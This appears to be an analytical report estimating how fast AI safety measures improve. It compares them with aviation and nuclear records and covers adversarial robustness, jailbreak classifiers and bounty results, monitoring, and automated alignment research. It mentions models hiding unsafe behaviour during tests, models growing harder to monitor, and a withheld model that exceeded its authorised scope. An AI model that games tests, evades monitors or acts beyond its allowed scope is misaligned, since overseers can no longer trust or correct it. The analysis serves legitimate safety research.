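| Sulphur dioxide that escapes the best scrubbers | About 20 years to 2004 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 6–9 years | Regulation, redesign |
| US reactor construction cost | Begun 1967–1972 | −0.21 | None | Changing designs and rules, indirect costs |
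| French reactor construction cost | 1970s to 1990s | −0.02 to −0.05 | None | Larger and more complex designs |
| South Korean reactor construction cost | 1971–2008 | 0.02 | 37 years | Repeated building of similar designs |

None of these safety measures improved by much more than 0.1 log points a year over the long run. In five years, risk falls by about a third at the airline rate, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls 243-fold at 3x a year. If AI safety improves only as fast as airline safety did, it will fall far behind AI capabilities.

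These rates don't rule out faster improvement in AI safety. They are low partly because older industries replace equipment slowly. Airlines replace aircraft over decades, and a new safety feature takes many years to reach most of the cars on the road. Most AI systems don't have this delay, since a developer can update every copy of a model that it hosts within hours.

### Learning from small failures

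Airlines and carmakers could improve safety because they had many failures to study, most of them much less severe than the worst case. American pilots have reported near misses to a confidential NASA system since 1976, so investigators can often find a hazard before it kills anyone.

AI developers have many small failures too, and they can keep a complete record of what a model did. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in N, a developer needs roughly 3N trials without a failure. Showing that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in 13.7 million conversations would therefore take about 41 million conversations without a failure. A popular chatbot can handle that many in a day or so, but someone still has to recognise the failures.

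This approach doesn't work for catastrophes, which are too rare to show a trend. Commercial nuclear reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, with three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. With only three events, the long-run accident rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to three times the observed rate, so we can't use these accidents to measure a yearly improvement.

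Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of accidents from near misses and from the failure rates of individual parts. Near misses help only if people share information about them. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there didn't know about the earlier incident and made a similar mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

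Independent checking seems to be much less common in AI safety than in aviation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie, who argues for more independent checking, classified all the papers himself. Even so, the upper limit of his 95 percent interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 28 percent.

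### Stable conditions

An accident record is most useful when the future resembles the past. Airliners stay in service for decades and fly similar routes in similar weather, so a fault that investigators find this year will probably still matter next year. Developers replace AI models within months, and users keep finding new tasks for them, so a low failure rate for last year's model on last year's tasks is weaker evidence of how safe the current model is.

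Aviation engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie argues that AI alignment lacks the historical failure rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make such a target meaningful. His argument is strongest for highly capable general-purpose systems, whereas a model that only sorts insurance claims may work under conditions stable enough for ordinary accident statistics.

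### Adversaries

Unlike the sulphur dioxide that a scrubber removes, attackers adapt to get past an AI model's safeguards, so the measured failure rate can rise again even if the model doesn't change.

Aviation has faced deliberate attacks too, and Barnett's figures include them. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that intruders couldn't break down, but these also made it harder to stop a pilot who wanted to crash the plane. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. Similarly, if an AI model is itself a possible source of danger, a safeguard against outside attackers may do nothing about it.

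Navaie also warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing. Volkswagen did something similar with pollution controls, programming millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their nitrogen oxides only while it lasted. Official tests showed low emissions for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, where some of the cars emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit. Falling failure rates in AI safety tests could be just as misleading unless someone also checks how the models behave in ordinary use.

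## AI safety techniques with a measured record

Researchers have tracked very few AI safety methods on the same test for more than a year or two. The longest record is of how well image-recognition models resist pictures altered to fool them. For chatbots, most of the evidence comes from comparing one version of a safeguard with the next. This gives a rate of improvement but little reason to think the rate will last.

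### A forecast of robustness

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning group at Berkeley ran a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Three measured capability: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in a video).

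The fourth measured adversarial robustness, which is how well a system performs on inputs deliberately altered to fool it. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and lorries. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly.

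| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Inside the 90 percent interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. The forecasters expected the failure rate to fall from 33.4 to 29.6 percent, but it apparently didn't fall at all. According to RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, the model that held the record in June 2022 dated from March 2021, before the contest began. Steinhardt found the contrast with the capability benchmarks somewhat worrying.

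The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Google published its 50.3 percent MATH score on 30 June 2022, the day the contest closed. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, MATH would also have fallen short of its forecast. The MMLU result depends less on the closing date, since DeepMind's Chinchilla had set that record in the spring.

The forecasters may also have been poor judges of AI. They earned about $20 per question on average, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranked them last among the groups it compared. But the results on MATH also surprised Samotsvety, a better-paid forecasting group with a strong record. Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 50 percent by 2026.

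Steinhardt's follow-up scored only MATH and MMLU, so it did not add a second robustness result. Capability forecasts have since improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates a survey whose median forecasts were mostly close to the outcomes. One robustness benchmark in one year is weak evidence that forecasters generally overestimate progress in safety research.

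### Eight years of RobustBench

RobustBench tests each defence with AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, and lowers the score if someone finds a stronger attack. The table gives some of the record-setting models from the RobustBench list as of April 2026. Ordinary accuracy is measured on unaltered pictures.

| Published | Robust accuracy | Failure rate under attack | Ordinary accuracy |
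|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 56.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 40.5% | 89.7% |
| October 2020 | 65.9% | 34.1% | 91.1% |
| March 2021 | 66.6% | 33.4% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 70.7% | 29.3% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 26.3% | 93.7% |

From 2018 to 2024, the failure rate fell by about 0.12 log points a year, which halves it in under six years. The decline slowed from roughly 0.18 log points a year until March 2021 to 0.07 afterwards. The later rate is close to the long-run decline in airline deaths. Forecasters had expected 70.4 percent for June 2022, but no model reached it until 2023. These rates are approximate because some entries use the conference date, which can be months after researchers first posted the paper.

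Nobody has beaten the 2024 record on CIFAR-10. On RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories, the top score of 42.7 percent dates from 2023. This may be more because researchers lost interest than because they ran out of ideas. The CIFAR-10 list has no entries from after 2024, and by then many robustness researchers had turned to language models.

A score of 100 percent is probably impossible. The paper that reported the 2024 record estimated that robust accuracy would level off at around 90 percent, since some alterations change a small picture so much that people misread it too. The gap to that ceiling shrank from 46 points to 16, a faster decline, at about 0.17 log points a year.

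RobustBench also records a safety tax, which is the accuracy that robust models lose on unaltered pictures. For comparison, it lists an ordinary model with 94.8 percent accuracy. The 2018 defence was 7.6 points less accurate than that model, and the 2024 defence was 1.1 points less accurate. The tax therefore fell sevenfold in six years, or 0.31 log points a year, much faster than the failure rate fell. These figures understate the tax, because the comparison model is old and the best image models now score above 99 percent on CIFAR-10. The 2024 defence is still more than five points less accurate than those models.

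Some of the reported progress later disappeared. One 2021 defence scores 71.3 percent against AutoAttack, which would have been a record by a wide margin, but only 64.2 percent against a stronger test. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 now score under 2 percent. The scores fell because testers found better ways to attack the same models. A forecaster who extrapolated from the originally published scores would have been far too optimistic, so a safety record is much more useful if someone keeps retesting the old entries.

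### Cheaper safeguards for chatbots

Companies that offer chatbots worry more about jailbreaks than about altered pictures. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it ignores its safety training, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a dangerous area, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, guards against universal jailbreaks with classifiers, models that read a conversation and stop it if it looks harmful. It trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed.

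Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. The first is the team's own rebuild of the 2025 design.

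| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries from testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

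Reading prompts and answers together made the safeguard harder to fool but half as expensive again. The researchers then cut costs in two steps.

In the first version, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10 percent of it to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without causing refusals, because each one only triggers a second check. This version uses 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier. A factor of three came from building the larger classifier on a newer model and running it more efficiently, so the two-stage design contributed a factor of only 1.8.

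The second step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As Claude processes each token, it produces thousands of internal numbers called activations, which are normally thrown away. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. It averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. In the paper's worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small classifier needs eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, where its score counts about as much as the classifier's. The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes.

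The whole system uses 3.5 percent as much compute as the 2025 design, a 29-fold reduction (3.4 log points) in about a year. This is faster than any cost decline in Farmer and Lafond's records and comparable to the fall in token prices. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1 percent when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

The percentage overhead depends on which model the classifier guards. Anthropic ran its month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose list price is a fifth of Opus 4's. If Sonnet also costs a fifth as much to run and the classifier costs the same, the overhead would be closer to 5 percent. The 29-fold figure is a better measure of technical progress because it compares the safeguards with each other.

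The compute savings were larger in laboratory tests than on real traffic. On a fixed set of about 7,000 test conversations, a probe and classifier together outperformed the newer classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. The production system used about a fourteenth as much compute as that classifier, judging by the figures Cunningham and colleagues give for each version. It sends more of its traffic to the compute-intensive second stage, and could have saved more by sending less.

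Further cost reductions at this rate would save little. For a model that costs $10,000 to run, the 2025 safeguard added $2,370 and the new one adds about $100, so another 24-fold reduction would save only about $96. There are also fewer obvious ways to reduce the cost further. The probe is already almost free, and training it on more than a quarter of the available examples didn't improve it.

The overhead excludes staff time and testing, which took more than 1,700 hours for the newest version alone. A developer has to repeat this work for each new model it releases, because a probe trained on one model's activations won't work on another's.

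### Did refusals and vulnerabilities fall too?

Anthropic reports that wrongful refusals fell 87 percent in a year, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, or 2.0 log points. But the newer paper's rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic, and refusals fell by about a third from that level, or 0.4 log points. The lower starting figure probably reflects a different setting, because raising the score at which a classifier acts makes it refuse less. The two middle versions refused less traffic than the final one, so refusals rose slightly in the last step while compute use fell.

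An average refusal rate can also hide much higher rates for some users. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. A rate of 0.05 percent means one refusal in 2,000 requests overall, but a chemist could be refused far more often.

The evidence that the safeguards became harder to break is weaker than the evidence that they came to need less compute. The researchers invited testers to find jailbreaks and counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 0.019 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries in the 2025 design and 0.005 in the newest system, a 3.7-fold improvement. However, the newest system's rate is based on a single vulnerability. If that system were no better than the 2025 design, chance alone would produce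 a gap this large about 15 percent of the time.

Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 4 percent of the time, so reading both sides of the conversation probably helped. These calculations treat every query as a separate try by an equally skilled person, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Payments and test questions also changed between rounds, and the systems guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model made little difference.

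No tester found a universal jailbreak that could get detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. The same was true of the preceding two-stage version until experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. One group's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to what a more determined group would find.

### Expert time as a measure

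Another way to measure a safeguard is to time how long experts take to defeat it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives such times for biological misuse. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for one released six months later, an increase of about 40-fold, or 3.7 log points.

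This figure is a poor basis for an annual rate because it compares only two models, and a safeguard that takes ten minutes to defeat leaves a lot of room for improvement. Annualised, it would be an improvement of more than 1,600x a year, faster than almost anything in the price records for AI models. The institute also found that safeguards varied widely between developers and kinds of misuse, and that it could eventually find universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

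Time has an advantage over success rates because it measures an attacker's effort. But once someone shares a universal jailbreak, the next user needs almost no effort. The measure also depends on the attackers' tools, so the same safeguard could take seven hours to defeat this year and one hour next year. The times in Anthropic's tests also don't rise steadily. The only universal jailbreak that testers found for the single classifier took 100 hours, while the one high-risk vulnerability in the much newer production system took 30.

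### The cost of alignment training

Unlike classifiers, which monitor a model from outside, alignment training changes how the model itself behaves. The best-known early measurement of its trade-offs comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Long Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on examples of good answers, then on people's judgements of which answers were better.

Training the largest version this way took about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. This training also improved performance for many users. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

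However, the trained models got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing some of the original training text back in, although the model still scored below GPT-3 on a few tests. These results contributed to a fairly common view that the benefits of alignment training make up for the losses. This view was easier to believe when the training mostly taught models to be helpful, which customers want anyway, than it is when the training teaches them to refuse.

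More recent work found that safety training reduced performance more in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Training on short, direct refusals cut harmful answers from about 60 percent of test requests to under 1 percent, but it also lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests by about 31 percentage points. Training on examples that kept the reasoning steps lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers about 30 percent of the time.

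Comparing InstructGPT with this study doesn't give a trend, because the models, tests and safety goals all differ. Huang and colleagues also used simple public datasets, whereas a large developer would mix safety examples into a much longer training process. To track the alignment tax over time, researchers would need to hold the level of safety fixed and measure how much performance each new generation of models loses. The level of safety matters because in the 2025 study the same model lost 7 or 31 points depending on how safe the training set made it.

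### AI systems as alignment researchers

Developers already use models for some safety work, such as writing the examples that train Anthropic's classifiers. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems working as alignment researchers had mitigated ten target failures. If systems like these can find fixes reliably, the amount of safety research would depend less on the number of trained people.

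This result is a single measurement at one date, so it can't show whether automated research is getting better. With only ten cases, even a perfect record is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with failure on about a quarter of similar problems.

Research is also much easier when it starts from a known failure. A researcher can then try many fixes and keep whichever scores best. AI systems are well suited to this, but the winning fix may work mainly on the test. Finding failures that nobody has identified is harder to automate because there is no score to improve. How much automation could speed up research overall depends on which of these tasks limits progress.

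### Models that are harder to monitor

Some measures of safety have got worse. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its earlier ones. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

A monitor's failure rate depends on the model it watches as well as on the monitor. If a monitor catches 95 percent of an old model's bad actions but only 80 percent of a new one's, its failure rate has risen fourfold, from 5 to 20 percent, even though the monitor and its running cost haven't changed. Restoring the old failure rate would take 1.39 log points of improvement, more than ten years' progress at RobustBench's average rate. This is the main reason to be careful with the impressive figures for classifiers, which come from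 tests on models that existed at the time.

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't count as progress in making models safe, though it could be read more favourably because the tests found a problem before the public release. Better tests reveal more failures, so the record of failures can get worse in the same year that safety work improves.

The table collects the rates that these records support. A positive number means improvement.

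| Measure | What stayed the same | Length of record | Log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of image models under attack | Pictures, size of alterations, standard attacks | 6 years | 0.12 on average, 0.07 since March 2021 |
| Ordinary accuracy lost to robustness | Pictures, comparison model | 6 years | 0.31 |
| Compute used by Anthropic's classifiers | The kind of misuse | 1 year | 3.4 |
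| Real traffic refused by the classifiers | The kind of misuse | 1 year | 0.4 in the same study, 2.0 from the 2025 figure |
| Vulnerabilities per query | Definition of a vulnerability | 1 year | 1.3, possibly by chance |
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | The kind of misuse | Two models, six months apart | 3.7 in six months |

The fastest rates of improvement come from short records, as they do in the price data for AI models. Costs also fell faster than failures for both image models and classifiers.

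### Do safety scores measure safety?

A more basic objection, raised by Richard Ren and colleagues in *Safetywashing* (2024), is that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. A developer could then train a larger model and present its higher score as safety progress without doing any safety research.

To test this, they collected dozens of models' scores on standard capability tests and combined them into a single capability score for each model, using the weighted average that captures the most variation between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and zero means they are unrelated.

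Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, each had a correlation of around 80 percent with model capability. The correlation was low for several tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks. More capable models scored higher on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where a lower score is safer.

Whether a safety metric tracks general capability can depend on its formula. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where lower is better. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence scores 0.09. Both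 are perfectly calibrated, but the more capable model scores much better. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score tracked capability very closely, while a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy did not.

If a larger model tells fewer falsehoods, its users seem better off even if the improvement came from greater capability rather than safety research. Such improvements are also easier to forecast, because the capability record is much longer. But greater capability makes a model more useful for building weapons, so a forecaster has to count the new dangers as well as the benefits. The capability record also doesn't show how much additional safety research would help, which someone deciding whether to fund that research needs to know.

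A second reply is that the companies with the most capable models also tend to spend the most on safety, so the two scores could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. Correlations across models can't show which explanation is right. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would be more informative.

A low correlation with capability also does not prove that a benchmark is good, because a test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. Some important safety problems, such as checking the work of a system that knows more than its supervisor, may be closely tied to capability, and researchers who avoided every correlated benchmark would neglect them. Ren and colleagues' more modest recommendation, to report the correlation alongside the score, avoids this problem.

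The objection applies only in part to the records for image models and classifiers. RobustBench's ordinary model is more accurate on unaltered pictures than the 2024 record-holder, yet it fails on every picture under attack, so accuracy alone doesn't produce robustness. But the record-holders also benefited from general growth in AI. The 2024 model trained on 300 million synthetic pictures in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000, and it used a much larger network. Anthropic's classifiers benefited too, since up to 30 percent of their saving over the single classifier, measured in log points, came from a newer underlying model and more efficient software.

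Comparing defences that use the same network design removes some of this effect. Many defences on RobustBench use a design called WideResNet-28-10. The lowest failure rate among them fell from 40.5 percent in 2019 to 32.3 percent in 2024, or about 0.05 log points a year. The lowest rate across all designs fell by about 0.09 log points a year over nearly the same period. So roughly half of the progress came with larger networks, and the other half includes the benefit of far more training data.

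## When improvement rates change: jumps and research effort

A forecast based on past improvement goes wrong if the rate changes. A breakthrough can bring decades of expected progress at once. The rate can also change when more or fewer people work on the problem, which may be why the record on RobustBench has stalled.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for technologies that had suddenly improved far more than their past trends predicted. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new version reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is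 95 years.

AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years ahead of the earlier trend. It called a jump "robust" if, in its judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the growth of British warships better.

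The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twelve had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. Many other trends had no jump of even ten years, including the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, the energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables.

### Nuclear weapons and superconductors

One of the largest of these jumps came with the invention of nuclear weapons. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is another 11 doublings. At the old rate, these would have taken about 5,600 years, though AI Impacts estimates about 7,000.

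However, AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar when nuclear weapons arrived. The project that built the first bombs cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Similarly, a new safety method could greatly reduce failures without reducing the safety tax.

The jump in superconductors was smaller, but it changed the later trend. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, though only below a certain temperature. The record temperature rose from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to somewhat over 30 in 1986, or about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists thought theory ruled out going much higher. In 1987, a new material superconducted at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times the old rate, so a forecaster who accepted the jump but went back to the old rate would have underestimated later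 records.

Some jumps come from steady progress that reaches a threshold. Planes got faster throughout the 1900s and 1910s, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane first flew that far without stopping. The plane averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Similarly, a monitor for AI agents might improve a little each year and suddenly become useful once it raises few enough false alarms for companies to leave it on.

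### How common are jumps?

The rate of 12 in 38 is probably much too high for a typical technology, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It collected about 90 suggested examples, partly by offering a reward for them and by searching for images of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts says its results give at most a loose upper bound on how often jumps happen.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps, and judged that 12 had a big jump. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in 50, or roughly 10 percent. For a technology that jumps at some point, he put the chance of a jump in any given year at about 1 percent. The chance for a technology picked at random is then about 0.1 percent a year, or 1 percent over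 a decade.

These estimates are rough. Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. A reader who had worked on the AI Impacts study pointed out that some entries on the list, such as robotics, are whole fields, which contain many technologies and so have more chances to include a jump than a single technology does. Another reader objected to the whole exercise, arguing that someone with enough hindsight can find a smooth curve behind almost any breakthrough.

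Measuring jumps in years also works badly for technologies that already improve quickly. At 3x a year, a thousandfold gain overnight is only about six years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count. Much smaller gains count when the trend is slow. At RobustBench's average rate, a new defence that cut the failure rate by 70 percent would be a ten-year jump. The study is therefore more useful for judging slow safety trends than fast trends in AI efficiency.

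### Steady progress can require growing effort

The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but progress would have slowed if the number of researchers had not grown. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

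To separate progress from effort, economists estimate the returns to research, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If both have grown at steady rates,

returns to research = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

with both rates in log points a year. For chips, a doubling every two years is 0.35 log points a year. An 18-fold rise in researchers over about 43 years is 0.067 log points a year. The returns were therefore about 5, so chip research remained very productive even though ideas were getting harder to find.

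Karthik Tadepalli makes the same calculation for AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026:

1. AI efficiency has grown by 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5x. This is a weighted average of four published estimates, half of it from the falling cost of running models.
2. Research effort has grown by 0.86 log points a year, or 2.4x, judging by staff numbers at leading AI companies.
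3. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives returns of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

AI efficiency has improved much faster than chip density, but its returns to research are about a fifth as high. Most of the difference in speed comes from growth in staff.

The historical rate of efficiency improvement is a poor guide if hiring slows. After years of growth at 0.86 log points a year, all past research amounts to only about 1.16 years of work at today's staffing (1 ÷ 0.86). If AI companies stopped adding researchers today, five more years of work would increase the total 5.3-fold and, with returns of 1.07, improve efficiency about sixfold. Extending the past rate of 0.92 log points a year would give a 100-fold gain. The sixfold estimate assumes that people still do the research and that adding researchers doesn't lead to duplicated work.

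### When AI does the research

Automation could have the opposite effect. If AI systems do the research, making them twice as efficient doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If returns are exactly 1, progress would then continue at a constant rate, and if they are lower, it would slow. If they are higher, each doubling would come sooner than the last, a self-sustaining acceleration that Tadepalli calls a software-driven intelligence explosion.

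At 1.07, the acceleration would be gentle at first, with each doubling of cumulative research taking about 5 percent less time than the one before. But Tadepalli's 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling would take 65 percent less time than the last at 2.52, and 46 percent more at 0.45.

In Tadepalli's model, capability has to grow fast enough along with efficiency. The model defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do. Research tasks depend on one another, so a company could run millions of efficient AI programmers and still have to wait for people to do the tasks the AI can't.

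Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of this share from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. He also estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

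Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input's value from its plausible range. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56 percent of them, capability returns in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. He says the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and the model simplifies a great deal. For example, it leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could hold back progress however many automated researchers there are.

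### Why the efficiency rate matters most

According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24 percent. An acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

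The central estimate of efficiency returns is very close to 1, so a small error can put it on the wrong side of 1. Capability returns are usually far enough above 1 that errors matter less. The four efficiency estimates also range from 0.09 to 1.17 log points a year. The lowest includes only gains that don't depend on training scale.

Changing the weights on the four estimates is enough to change the result. We calculate that equal weights would lower the efficiency rate to 0.79 and the returns to 0.92, which is too low for an acceleration. Leaving out the lowest estimate and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the returns to 1.26.

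The returns also depend on how research effort is measured. If experiment compute counts as an input alongside staff, research effort has grown by about 1.15 log points a year, and the returns fall to 0.80.

### Other estimates of the returns

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) are more confident that progress would accelerate. They start from the point where AI can do all AI research, so no remaining human tasks slow it down. Companies could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Eth and Davidson compare efficiency gains in several fields with growth in the number of researchers, and conclude that the returns to research effort are probably above 1.

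Eth and Davidson consider two main obstacles: with a fixed number of chips, companies can run only so many experiments at once, and training a new model can take months. They reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. This is reasonable, but it holds only if those savings keep up with demand from a much larger number of researchers who want to run experiments.

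Tadepalli collects several other estimates. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) based theirs on data from image recognition, Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) on data from computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) on data from image recognition and language models.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
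| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson co-wrote two of them and several draw on image recognition. All the studies also rely on periods when people did nearly all the research and compute was growing quickly. The returns could be different when AI systems do the research on a fixed number of chips.

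### Would automation speed up safety research too?

If AI systems can do capability research, they can presumably do safety research as well. A common plan is to automate alignment research step by step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this plan before criticising it. Developers first confirm that an AI agent isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. The agent then helps human researchers study a slightly more capable successor and estimate the chance that the successor is scheming. If the chance is low enough, the successor joins the research team and helps study the next agent. People hand over more of the work each time.

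This plan has advantages. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the research needed to check it may be feasible. Cheaper AI would also lower the cost of safety research, as it does for capability research. AI systems have already mitigated ten known alignment failures, though *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that this may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

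Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that much of alignment research is of this harder kind. Capability researchers can train a model, test it and quickly see whether it improved. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and people often misjudge how much such evidence shows.

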